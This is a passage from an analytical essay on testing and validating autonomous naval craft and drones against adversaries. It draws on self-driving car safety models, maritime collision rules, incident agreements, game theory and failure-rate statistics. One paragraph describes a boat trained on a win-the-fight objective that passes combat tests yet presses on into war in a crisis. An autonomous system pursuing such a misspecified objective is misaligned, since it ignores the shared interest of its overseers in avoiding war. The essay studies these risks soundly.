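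RSS deals with such a driver by assigning blame. Hasuo explains the drivers' duties as a kind of contract, in which each car must comply and may assume that the others will. After a crash, whoever broke the contract is liable. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, accepts that a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing about a neighbouring driver who is intent on hitting it. A carmaker can tolerate this, because it mainly needs to know which crashes it is liable for. But a navy that has lost a boat gains little from establishing that the enemy was at fault. A safe distance is also harder for a navy to keep. Cars harm each other on contact, whereas some missiles have a range of tens or hundreds of kilometres, so a gap that ruled out harm could be wider than the strait itself.

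### Where the limits come from

The proof is reliable only if *B* and the other limits on what drivers do are accurate. IEEE 2846, a standard that an engineers' association published in April 2022, lists the limits that developers need in common driving situations. For instance, they need figures for how hard the car ahead might brake and how fast a vehicle alongside might drift across. The standard turns "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour into maximum and minimum values for speed, acceleration, braking and heading. It does not guarantee overall safety, as the IEEE working group points out, and it does not cover errors by the car's own sensors.

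Developers still have to find values for the limits. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, took theirs from nearly three hours of drone video of a German university campus, which showed 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They counted behaviour as foreseeable if it was technically possible and happened at a credible or measurable rate. For each situation, they set the limit at the most extreme value in the recordings. In 328 cases of one car following another, the hardest braking by the car in front was about 2 m/s², a quarter of the limit in the worked example. Almost any car can brake much harder than that, but nobody had reason to during those three hours. Such a limit describes what people usually do, and an opponent who learned it would have good reason to exceed it.

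*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that the surroundings can make a situation unsafe even when every vehicle follows RSS, and that the formulas need correct measurements. For example, the car behind may be unable to brake at 4 m/s² if it reaches a patch of ice. Engineers can allow for ice with a larger margin, because the margin they choose does not affect where ice forms.

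### Warships in peacetime

Ships also have traffic rules, the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), which cover warships as well as merchant ships. When two powered ships are on crossing courses, the one that has the other on its right must give way. According to *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019), the give-way ship must take early and substantial action to keep clear, while the other, the stand-on ship, holds its course and speed. If the give-way ship fails to yield, the stand-on ship may turn, and it must turn once the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone.

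As in RSS, each captain can plan on the other's next move. But the rules don't define "early" and "substantial" numerically. The drafters had human seafarers in mind, as *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) notes, and expected them to use judgement. An engineer who wanted a proof would have to choose specific distances and angles, and another navy's engineers might choose different ones.

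Rival warships also shadow and provoke each other, which merchant ships seldom do. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which required their ships to keep clear of one another and stop practising attacks by aiming weapons at passing vessels. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security, concludes that the agreement made collisions and near-collisions fewer and less severe. But Soviet warships were still shouldering American ships aside in the 1980s, and two reportedly bumped US Navy vessels in February 1988. Relations between the two governments also warmed and cooled over those years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the agreement.

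Shared rules have worked less well in the Pacific. In 2014 the region's navies adopted a voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, and the United States and China cited it in a bilateral memorandum. Chinese warships still passed dangerously close to American ones in 2018, and in the Taiwan Strait in 2023.

One such encounter ended in a collision on 11 August 2025 near Scarborough Shoal, a reef that both China and the Philippines claim. The Philippine coast guard ship *Suluan* was helping to escort a supply vessel when a Chinese coast guard cutter approached *Suluan* from behind, firing its water cannon, while the Chinese destroyer *Guilin* crossed from the right at high speed to cut it off. *Suluan* accelerated out of the way, and the cutter hit the destroyer. The impact crushed about nine metres of the cutter's bow, according to The Maritime Executive's *After One Year, China Acknowledges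 Fatal South China Sea Collision*. A year later, Chinese officials appeared to acknowledge that two of their coast guards had died.

The head of the Philippine armed forces believed the destroyer had meant to ram *Suluan*, The Maritime Executive reported in *China Coast Guard Appears to Run MOB Search After Collision*. The defence publisher Janes thought Beijing had probably authorised its navy to ram. Both inferred this from how the ships moved. If they are right, at least one captain had abandoned the duty that the collision rules depend on. Yet the two ships that collided belonged to the same country and could presumably talk by radio. In RSS, a car can deal with each neighbour separately only because none is allowed to cut in recklessly. Here one ship did cut in, and *Suluan*'s escape put the other two at risk of hitting each other. People were steering all three ships, and the deaths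 did not lead to a war.

Both sides continue to appeal to the rules. In July 2026 a Chinese vessel turned a water cannon on a Philippine fisheries ship at the same shoal, and a Philippine official called this a breach of the COLREGs, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *China fires water cannon on Philippine ship at Scarborough Shoal, Manila says*. After another collision on 18 September, the Philippine coast guard said that a Chinese vessel had rammed a boat on a resupply mission (*China vessel rams and damages Philippine boat on refuelling mission*, AsiaOne, 2026). Feng and Fan's *Exclusive footage shows Philippine vessel repeatedly cutting across CCG vessel’s bow* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, said that the Philippine vessel had crossed from the right twice within ten minutes and accelerated before the impact. A Chinese maritime scholar told the newspaper that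 this violated the COLREGs, and China's coast guard complained that the vessel had deliberately changed course and sped up to cut across the Chinese ship's bow.

In an ordinary crossing, a ship that comes from the right is the stand-on ship, so the Chinese vessel would have had to give way. But a stand-on ship must hold its course and speed, and Beijing complains that this one did neither. Each government can therefore find a rule that the other side broke. A carmaker in a similar dispute can expect a court to settle it, and can then adjust its software to the ruling. The two navies have no court whose verdict both must accept.

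Uncrewed craft fit these rules badly. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then collided with it, and the drone crashed. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* argues that the pilot's actions would have violated the Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had been a crewed aircraft. Lawyers also disagree about whether an uncrewed boat is a "vessel". Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* explains that the COLREGs define a vessel as a watercraft that people use, or could use, for transport on water. A small drone that carries only sensors may not meet that definition.

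Uncrewed ships also have trouble with ordinary traffic. According to DefenseScoop, the US Navy counted 14 "inappropriate interactions" between its uncrewed ships and others on one deployment. Nobody had been trying to cause them, and in one case a blocked antenna had left a blind spot. Officers considered these interactions the most useful results of the voyage because they could use them to correct the software.

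### Open combat

Once two navies are fighting, neither has to give way to the other's ships. Both are still bound by the law of armed conflict, which limits whom a force may attack and by what means, and protects civilians, the wounded and soldiers who surrender. Testers can take some guidance from it, for instance that a weapon must recognise a hospital ship. But the law places no general duty on an enemy to behave predictably, and it expressly allows ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false radio messages. It therefore permits much of the behaviour that would count as unforeseeable in a car's safety case.

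Some bans in the law of war are partly self-enforcing. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), give the example of perfidy, such as pretending to surrender in order to attack. A force that does this teaches its enemy to stop accepting surrenders, so its own soldiers may be refused when they later try to surrender. A ban on killing those who surrender works similarly, because troops who expect to be killed if they surrender keep fighting.

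Other rules collapse when obeying them becomes too dangerous. For centuries, prize law governed how warships and licensed private raiders could stop and seize merchant ships. Captains could attack only certain ships and had to provide for the safety of the crews. Submarines could not follow these rules safely in the First World War because they had to surface, which exposed them to attack. This led to unrestricted submarine warfare. Prize law is a close parallel to rules for autonomous weapons because it also had to control armed craft that were out of their commanders' reach.

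Short of open war, rival forces can keep to agreed limits even when people are killed. India and China had agreed to restrict forces along their disputed border, and in 2020 their troops fought a deadly clash there with fists and clubs. CNAS suggests that the agreements kept firearms out of the fight and may have saved lives. The soldiers chose to limit the weapons they used, and an autonomous weapon would have to be programmed with a similar restraint. Cooperation on the border has since broken down further, and some Indians now consider the agreements almost meaningless.

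A safety case for the patrol boats in the strait would therefore need at least two sets of assumptions. For peacetime, a tester could assume that vessels usually follow the collision rules, and add the known breaches, such as close passes and ramming. For combat, the tester would have to drop most of these assumptions. The boat's software would also need to determine which set applied, and in a crisis the two governments might disagree about that.

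### How opponents exploit obedience

An opponent who knows that a machine will always obey a rule can use the rule to control it. Robotaxis already have this problem in a mild form. In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo robotaxi, banged on the windows and tried to open the doors. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) notes that the company's cars remain very cautious near pedestrians. The passenger said he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked, and he liked that the car's cameras were recording. By the standards of RSS, a car that stands still and hits nobody has done well, even though its passenger is stuck. A military vehicle that stopped when surrounded might be an easy target.

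Waymo has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", one of its managers told The Wall Street Journal (*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025), because overly passive ones become disruptive. An assertive car is harder to block as long as the people around it would rather step aside than be hit.

At sea, an opponent can exploit the duty to give way in a similar manner. In an invented example, an autonomous patrol boat guards a channel at 15 knots. Whenever another vessel approaches from the right on a collision course, the boat turns 60 degrees off its course and holds that heading for three minutes, which moves it about 1.2 kilometres sideways. If an opponent sends five cheap speedboats one after another, before the boat can return to its track, they can push it six kilometres out of position without firing a shot or breaking a rule. A human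 captain would probably see the pattern by the third speedboat. A programmer could add an exception for repeated approaches, but then the opponent could look for what triggers it, and honest sailors could no longer be sure that the boat would give way.

Opponents can find such rules by experiment. CNAS points out that a rival might provoke an uncrewed vessel to see how it reacts, which would reveal its programming or, if a person is steering it remotely, that person's training. Rivals can also use the law as a pretext. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines, and China's defence ministry presented this as a duty to protect shipping, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. China returned the drone several days later. After Iran tried to take American sea drones in 2022, the strategist Peter Singer asked in Defense One (2022) what the best response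 would be and which lines neither side should cross. Crewed ships have customs for such encounters, but there is little precedent for the capture of an uncrewed vessel.

The usual tests for cars would miss many of these tricks, because carmakers mainly want to find crashes that their own car could have avoided. *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (2021) trains simulated attackers to provoke accidents, but treats a crash as no use for improving the driving software if the attacker suddenly changes lane and hits the car. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* uses model drivers to sort crashes in much the same way. Setting such crashes aside makes sense on public roads, where deliberate attackers are rare and no change to the software would have helped. A military tester would have to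 keep the crashes that the software can't avoid, since an enemy will try to cause them and a commander may be able to prevent them by sending the vehicle another way or not sending it.

Some research on cars does account for malicious drivers. In *D4+*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) write a safety condition in formal logic, then search for manoeuvres by a malicious driver that make an automated vehicle violate it. They hope designers can use the results to work out which ranges of behaviour such a driver cannot exploit.

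### An agreement for autonomous systems

Rivals could write new rules for their machines. Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 agreement and on prize law. It would set rules of the road for autonomous aircraft and vessels, particularly in disputed areas. Governments could share information about where they deploy them and set up a hotline for incidents. They might also mark autonomous craft with lights or radio signals, or keep them out of some areas.

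The proposal does not require either side to reveal its code, because an observer can see how close a drone comes and whether it turns away without seeing how it makes decisions. A tester who knows the agreed limits on the other side's movements can check a boat against every movement within those limits, much as RSS checks a car against braking up to *B*. Each navy could do this without access to the other's boats.

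Horowitz and Scharre's main example is a rule that autonomous systems fire only after someone has fired at them. A state could announce this rule on its own by warning others that its uncrewed ships will shoot back. If every state did the same, no machine would fire the first shot. Horowitz and Scharre compare the announcement to a driver saying that he will keep to the right and suggesting that others do the same, which works if everyone wants to avoid a crash.

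Such a rule could have stopped the exchange in the strait, because the first boat would have held its fire when the second jammed it. CNAS recommends another rule, an agreement not to blind the sensors of uncrewed craft or disrupt their communications. Under that agreement, the second boat would not have jammed the first to begin with. Either rule would have been enough, but only if both navies had programmed their boats to follow it and the boats could correctly tell when someone had fired or jammed.

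Outsiders can check some promises much better than others. CNAS thinks a rival could verify an uncrewed vessel's position, speed, lights, radio broadcasts and routine manoeuvres, and in some cases whether it is armed. The rival could not readily verify whether a person or a program is in control, or what the vessel will do when another ship attacks it or comes very close. The shoot-second rule belongs to this last group. A navy could watch a rival's boats hold their fire for years and still not know what they would do in such an encounter.

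Shared rules would also hold only if states gained little by cheating, as the history of submarines suggests. Altmann and Sauer's worry about swarms applies to fleets too, since CNAS warns that in naval missile warfare the side that first attacks effectively is likely to win. A state could therefore keep the shoot-second rule more easily with cheap, scattered boats it can accept losing than with a few expensive ones that carry most of its fleet's missiles.

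There has been little detailed work on any of this. The charity adviser Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study the idea. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that a participant at a workshop that followed guessed that people had spent more hours on such measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all the time before. Countries would also have to follow any text they agreed on. Scharre said in the Harvard International Review interview *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons* that a document countries ignore "is not going to be helpful".

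CNAS's own draft would let either side exempt its uncrewed systems at any time from every measure except a ban on carrying nuclear weapons. Without such a clause, governments might refuse to sign. CNAS also expects that governments might set the rules aside in a full-blown crisis, partly because leaders can risk or shoot down a drone to show resolve without killing anyone, which might keep the confrontation from growing. But an uncrewed boat that had tested well against an opponent who followed the rules would then face one who had suspended them, and its navy might have only hours to find out how the boat behaves.

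## Whether the other side also wants to avoid a collision

A driver who runs a stop sign will normally still brake if another car appears, because a crash would hurt both drivers. This shared motive protects a self-driving car when other drivers break the rules, but not when an attacker is trying to hit it.

### What other drivers contribute to a safe record

If a self-driving car brakes hard by mistake, the outcome depends on the driver behind. If that driver is alert and has left enough room, there is no crash and nobody records the mistake. A car's crash record therefore depends on the people around it as well as its software.

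Cummings has sorted self-driving car crashes in California by cause. The data covered more than 200 crashes involving Cruise, Waymo and Zoox over about two years to late 2023, according to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025):

- in 50 per cent, another vehicle ran into the back of the self-driving car;
- 33 per cent followed an unexpected action by someone else;
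- in 10 per cent, the car failed to detect something;
- in 7 per cent, the car detected everything but planned badly.

Many of the unexpected actions were ordinary mistakes by other drivers. For example, some self-driving cars detected vehicles backing out of driveways but did not slow down or sound the horn, and hit them. Others hit the doors of cars that had just parked. Competent city drivers have learned to anticipate such mistakes, so they prevent many crashes that other people would have caused.

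Cummings attributes the crashes from behind to possible false detections, in which the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and surprises the driver following it. It worries her that these crashes make up half the total, compared with about 30 per cent for human drivers. But a share can rise just because other kinds of crash have become rarer. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared rates instead in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They took the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024, kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. Per mile, Waymos ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often. The 40 per cent figure comes from only 13 crashes,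 and its margin of error just includes the possibility of no difference.

A gap like this would be expected if the result depends on both drivers. Software can almost eliminate collisions in which its own car rear-ends another, but it has much less influence over the driver following it.

More recent figures fit the same pattern. In September 2026 Waymo published an analysis of 270 million miles without a human driver. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against an expected 404 for human drivers, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, against an expected 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of the Waymo cars' injury crashes, against about a sixth for human drivers. Cummings's 50 per cent is therefore compatible with self-driving cars being hit from behind less often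 than other cars. Waymo did this analysis itself, but Teoh and colleagues had found a similar reduction in injury crashes, 81 per cent, for the earlier years.

The cause of the remaining rear-end crashes is less clear. Companies black out parts of nearly all their reports, so it is often hard to tell why a car braked. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed the 45 most serious Waymo crashes from mid-February to mid-August 2025 and found that the Waymo was standing still in 24 of them. One had stopped for a red light, not because of a false detection. In another of the 45, a Waymo in Phoenix braked for a real cat, and several cars hit the Waymo and one another.

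Over nearly all of these miles, the people near the car were trying not to hit it, so the record provides very little evidence of how the car would fare among drivers who wanted to hit it.

### Two drivers at a junction

Game theorists describe such encounters with a payoff table, which lists what each side gains or loses from every combination of choices. In an invented example, two cars reach a junction at the same moment. A driver who passes without delay loses nothing, and one who lets the other go first loses 1. If both wait, each loses 2, and if they crash, each loses 1,000. Each cell of the table gives the northbound driver's result first.

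| | Eastbound driver waits | Eastbound driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Northbound driver waits | −2, −2 | −1, 0 |
| Northbound driver goes | 0, −1 | −1,000, −1,000 |

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other, and a priority rule tells them who should do what. The driver with priority still has to trust the other one to wait. If *p* is the chance that the other driver goes anyway, then

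- going costs 1,000·*p* on average;
- waiting costs *p* + 2·(1 − *p*), or 2 − *p*.

Going is better only if *p* is below about 1 in 500. Drivers can be this confident at thousands of junctions because the other driver would also lose 1,000. Both also gain by being predictable, so they use indicators and slow down early.

People can exploit a car if they know it will always wait, and the e-bike riders in Los Angeles were not the first to do so. In 2024 a woman was riding in a Waymo in San Francisco when two men stood in front of it and asked for her phone number. One of them did this "so that it would come to a complete stop", she wrote in a post quoted by Futurism. She told KQED that the encounter lasted a few minutes. Hoodline (2026) reports that in the same year a man covered a robotaxi's sensors with passengers inside, and vandals spray-painted another while three women sat in it. Protesters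 had already discovered that a traffic cone on the bonnet would stop a robotaxi, and in July 2023 the group Safe Street Rebel encouraged others to try it, according to Fortune (2024).

The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes more recent cases like these, and Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) reports on a passenger left helpless during an act of vandalism. In one recent case, Waymo told riders that it would not remotely order the car to leave while someone was standing nearby, and passengers cannot take over the driving. Hoodline points out that the car is working as designed when it stays put in this situation.

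The people who block robotaxis don't want a collision either. Suppose such a person gains 1 unit of value from stopping a car and would lose 1,000 if it ran him over. Blocking the car is worthwhile if the chance that it keeps going is below about 1 in 1,000. He can be sure of that with a robotaxi, but not with a frightened or angry human driver. Waymo could make him unsure again by having its cars occasionally drive at people, but that could not be justified in any safety case.

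### An attacker who wants the collision

In early 2024 Ukrainian drone boats packed with explosives sank the Russian missile ship *Ivanovets* by running into its hull. Ukraine also destroys Russian attack drones with small interceptor drones that fly into them or explode beside them. In these attacks, the attacker wants a collision and has nobody on board who could get hurt. People steer many of these craft by video link, but the same would be true if software steered them. A target that brakes to avoid a crash, as a good driver would, only becomes easier to hit.

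One way to plan against such an attacker is to ignore motives altogether. The defender works out every place that the attacker could reach and stays away from all of them. Suppose that a supply boat with a speed of 10 m/s is 6 kilometres from a defended harbour, while a drone boat with a top speed of 20 m/s is 15 kilometres from the same harbour:

- the supply boat needs 6,000 / 10 = 600 seconds to get in;
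- the drone boat needs at least 15,000 / 20 = 750 seconds.

The drone boat cannot catch the supply boat on the way either. If it could reach some point on the route first, it could continue to the harbour and, being faster, arrive there first too. The supply boat's captain needs to know the attacker's top speed, but not its intentions or how its software works. If the top speed is actually 30 m/s, the attacker can reach the harbour in 500 seconds and the guarantee no longer holds.

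Worst-case planning works here because the sea is open and a refuge is within reach, but a car in traffic has neither. On a two-way road, an oncoming car might pass with 2 metres to spare. If its driver steered across at 4 m/s², it would cover those 2 metres in one second. In that time, two cars each travelling at 20 m/s get 40 metres closer to each other. To stay out of reach, a self-driving car would have to keep off the road whenever another car was coming.

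Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, put this difficulty into mathematics. They use a number *h* for the safety margin, and count the car as safe as long as *h* is not negative. A worst-case planner must always choose its steering and braking so that, even if everyone else does the most harmful thing they can,

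rate of change of *h* ≥ −α(*h*)

where α is a function that equals zero when no margin is left and grows with the margin. The car may therefore use up a large margin quickly but a small one only slowly, and it may never go below zero. A car that can always satisfy this condition is safe among hostile drivers. In real traffic, however, there may be no steering or braking that satisfies it, or only driving so timid that the car hardly moves.

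Cosner and colleagues therefore divide the work among the drivers, much as RSS divides duties. They learn each driver's share from recordings of human driving, assuming that all the recorded drivers accepted some such division. For example, suppose that a car joining a road and a car already on it must together reduce their closing speed by 4 m/s. Recordings might show that the joining driver usually contributes 3 m/s and the other driver 1 m/s. If each contributes that share, they achieve the required reduction and neither has to plan for the worst. If the joining driver speeds up by 2 m/s instead, the other car has to take off 6 m/s alone, and it may not be able to brake that much in time.

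### What a defender can guarantee

A warship that has to guard a strait cannot stay out of reach of every drone boat. Suppose it has one gun, which can cover either the bow or the stern, and the attackers choose which end to aim for. The next table gives the results of 100 attacks, with the attackers' gain first and the ship's loss second.

| | Gun covers the bow | Gun covers the stern |
|---|---|---|
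| Drone boats attack the bow | 20, −20 | 80, −80 |
| Drone boats attack the stern | 60, −60 | 40, −40 |

The two numbers in every cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. A driver gains by letting others know what he will do, but the ship's captain helps the attackers if he is predictable. If he always covers the bow, they will go for the stern and score 60 hits, and if he always covers the stern, they will go for the bow and score 80.

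The captain can do better by tossing a coin before each attack. Attacks on the bow then score 20 hits half the time and 80 the other half, an average of 50. Attacks on the stern score 60 or 40, which also averages 50, so the attackers cannot expect more than 50 hits whatever they do. They can secure that average by choosing their target at random, with a one-in-four chance of attacking the bow. Neither side can therefore improve on this result.

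In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every game of this kind has such a solution. His minimax theorem covers any zero-sum game between two sides that each have a finite list of options:

max over *p* of (min over *q* of Σ *p*ᵢ·*q*ⱼ·*a*ᵢⱼ) = min over *q* of (max over *p* of Σ *p*ᵢ·*q*ⱼ·*a*ᵢⱼ)

where

- *a*ᵢⱼ is the attackers' gain when they choose option *i* and the defender chooses option *j*;
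- *p*ᵢ is the probability with which the attackers choose option *i*;
- *q*ⱼ is the probability with which the defender chooses option *j*.

The left side is the most the attackers can guarantee themselves, and the right side is the lowest limit the defender can put on their gains. The theorem is that the two are equal. A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities, such as the captain's coin toss.

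This is a serious reply to the view that nobody can validate a weapon against a hostile and secretive enemy. The captain's guarantee holds even if the attackers follow no rules, share no interests with him and change their behavior from one day to the next. Even if they read his software in advance, they would still average no more than 50 hits, as long as they could not predict the coin. A force in a zero-sum fight can therefore be open about its method without letting the enemy manipulate it, which eases the dilemma Scharre described.

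The guarantee has limits even when the table is complete. It holds on average over many attacks, but a ship may sink in the first. An average of 50 hits in 100 attacks is also poor protection. The hit rates in the table have to come from testing the gun against boats that move like the enemy's.

Leaving out a row, meaning one of the attackers' options, does more damage. Suppose the attackers have secretly built a craft that approaches underwater and scores 90 hits whichever end the gun covers. They will use it every time, and the captain's promised maximum of 50 becomes 90. The theorem is still true, but the captain applied it to a table that omitted the underwater craft. Something similar happened over the Black Sea, where Russian helicopters had been hunting drone boats that could not shoot back. On 31 December 2024, Ukraine's military intelligence agency announced that one of its boats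 had shot down a helicopter with a missile.

Programs that search for winning tactics can find some missing rows, but only among moves that their simulator allows. A designer can also set limits from physics, for instance by assuming that no boat of a given size goes faster than 100 knots. Such a limit may hold against anything the enemy has built, but it is likely to be so loose that, like the car that cannot leave home, the planner has no safe move.

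### Two patrols in a crisis

The minimax argument also assumes that the other side gains whatever you lose, but two governments that fear a war would both reject that assumption. Suppose two rival patrols meet in a disputed channel, and each can press on or turn back. If only one presses on, its government gains 50 and the other government loses 50. If both press on, they start a war in which each side loses 1,000.

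| | Patrol B turns back | Patrol B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol A turns back | 0, 0 | −50, 50 |
| Patrol A presses on | 50, −50 | −1,000, −1,000 |

This table resembles the one for the junction, since the worst result is again the same for both. But giving way now costs 50 instead of 1, and the two sides recognise no common rule about who should do it. If *p* is the chance that patrol B presses on, then

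- pressing on brings patrol A an average of 50·(1 − *p*) − 1,000·*p*;
- turning back brings it −50·*p*.

Pressing on is the better choice as long as *p* is below 1 in 20. For the driver at the junction, the threshold was much lower, at 1 in 500. If each patrol presses on at random in one encounter out of 20, neither can do better by changing its own behaviour, and both press on in one encounter out of 400. With 100 encounters a year, that means a war about every four years, even though neither side wants one.

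Worst-case planning works poorly here. The worst result of turning back is −50 and the worst result of pressing on is −1,000, so a worst-case planner always turns back. An opponent who notices this can press on every time, just as people step in front of robotaxis. A navy could instead announce that its autonomous boats will never turn back, which would force the other navy to give way if it believed the announcement. But if both navies program their boats this way, the first meeting starts a war.

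A mistake in the software's objective could have the same result. Engineers might reward a boat in simulation for its own side's score minus the enemy's, a natural way to teach it to win a fight. In the crisis table, pressing on then scores 100 if the other boat turns back and 0 if it does not, since a war harms both sides equally. Turning back scores 0 if the other boat also turns back and −100 if it presses on. Pressing on is therefore the better choice whatever the other boat does. A boat trained on this objective could pass every combat test and still be dangerous in a crisis, because the objective ignores the one interest the two governments share, which is avoiding a war.

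The loss of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea in March 2023 suggests that the other side does want to avoid a collision. The Russian fighter that hit the drone's propeller nearly crashed as well, according to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023). A fighter could have shot the drone down from a distance with little risk to itself. Instead, the Russians dumped fuel on the drone and cut in front of it, which looks more like trying to make a rival turn back than like an attack.

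Michigan Public (2023) reported that Russia denied any contact and said the drone had crashed after its own sharp manoeuvre. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, said the interception and aggressive flying were intentional, but he did not know whether the collision was. He refused to call it an act of war and said the United States did not seek armed conflict with Russia, according to National Review.

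The incident was the first physical contact between American and Russian forces since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 (Arms Control Association, *Russian Jet Strikes U.S. Drone Over Black Sea*). It brought the two countries closer to direct conflict than at any time since the invasion, according to the Associated Press report in PBS's *Secretary Austin, Gen. Milley say U.S. has resumed contact with Russia* (2023). The next day their defence ministers spoke by telephone for the first time since October. Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, said being able to "pick up the phone" would help prevent miscalculation.

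This is evidence against treating every encounter between armed rivals as zero-sum. A tester can reasonably assume that a rival government in a crisis would rather avoid a war, and can check whether a patrol boat leaves that government time and room to back down. But the tester cannot assume that the rival's boat will turn away as another driver would. Also, the only aircraft lost had nobody on board, and the two ministers had a day to act on their common interest, whereas two autonomous boats might leave them only seconds.

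The shared interest also weakens when each side fears that the other is about to strike. Suppose each side loses 1,000 if both fire at once, and a side that holds its fire and gets hit first loses 1,200. If a successful first striker still loses 800, a commander does better to hold fire unless the chance of an enemy attack is above 80 per cent. If fast weapons reduce the first striker's loss to 200, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. In the strait, software that mistakes a turn to avoid a fishing net for the start of an attack could estimate the chance to be above either threshold, even though both governments want peace.

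## Whether an opponent's behaviour has stable statistics

A carmaker's estimate of future collisions is useful only if next year's traffic resembles last year's, which it usually does. An armed opponent has good reason to change its behaviour from one year to the next, and it gains most from changes that make the other side's weapons fail.

### From miles without a crash to a failure rate

Suppose a car drives *n* miles without a fatal crash. Its true rate of fatal crashes may still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. Statisticians therefore ask how high the rate could be before such a clean record became implausible. If the chance of a fatal crash in any one mile is λ (lambda), and the miles are independent of one another, the chance of *n* clean miles in a row is (1 − λ)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives

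(1 − λ)ⁿ = 0.05, and so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − λ) ≈ 3/λ

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − λ) is about −λ when λ is small. If the rate were any higher than 3/*n*, a clean record would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of occurring. So *n* failure-free miles bound the rate at about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. The rule also works for landings or missile shots: 3,000 shots without a failure bound the failure rate at about 1 in 1,000.

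In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. To measure such a rate to within 20 per cent, the same fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles came from a commercial service, not from a test before release.

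The bound holds only if every mile carries the same risk and future miles come from the same mix of roads, weather and drivers. Phil Koopman, an American specialist in self-driving car safety, has noted that such assumptions are normally wrong even in traffic, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers. The post still treats the calculation as a useful best case. If a company has too little evidence to support its claim even when nothing changes, the claim is certainly too optimistic. The post also favours asking how much clean driving adds to the confidence engineers already had from the car's design. For a weapon, some of that earlier confidence rests on guesses about the enemy.

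### Running the dangerous cases more often

In a simulator, testers do not have to wait for dangerous events to come up by chance. They can run them far more often than they occur in reality and then correct for having done so, a method called importance sampling. The formula is

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) · *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)

where

- *N* is the number of simulated runs, and *x*ᵢ is the scenario in run *i*;
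- *f*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the car fails in that run and 0 if it does not;
- *q*(*x*ᵢ) is how often the testers choose that scenario;
- *p*(*x*ᵢ) is how often it occurs in real traffic.

In an invented example, one motorway encounter in 10,000 is a violent cut-in. The car crashes in one violent cut-in out of 1,000, and never otherwise. Testers who drew encounters as they occur in traffic would see about one crash in 10 million runs. Suppose they do 20,000 runs instead and make half of them violent cut-ins. They will see about 10 crashes, and each one gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002:

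10 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 1 in 10 million

This rate is correct, and the testers needed 20,000 runs to estimate it. They would have needed about 100 million runs to see 10 crashes by chance.

The simulator supplies everything in this calculation except *p*, the behaviour distribution, which describes how often other people do each thing. The testers have to take it from recordings of real traffic. Suppose the other driver is an enemy who cuts in violently every time. Then *p* is 1 for violent cut-ins, each crash gets a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2, and the estimate becomes 10 × 2 / 20,000, or 1 in 1,000. This failure rate is 10,000 times as high as before, although the simulated crashes are the same. If the enemy also works out which cut-ins caused the ten crashes and uses only those, the car will crash every time.

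A tester who refuses to guess *p* can report only a worst case. Once simulation reveals a single manoeuvre that always makes the system fail, the worst case is failure in every encounter, which is true but doesn't much help a commander decide whether to use the system. Scenarios that the testers never run are a different problem, because they add nothing to the sum however often the enemy uses them.

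### A flaw that occurs once in a million encounters

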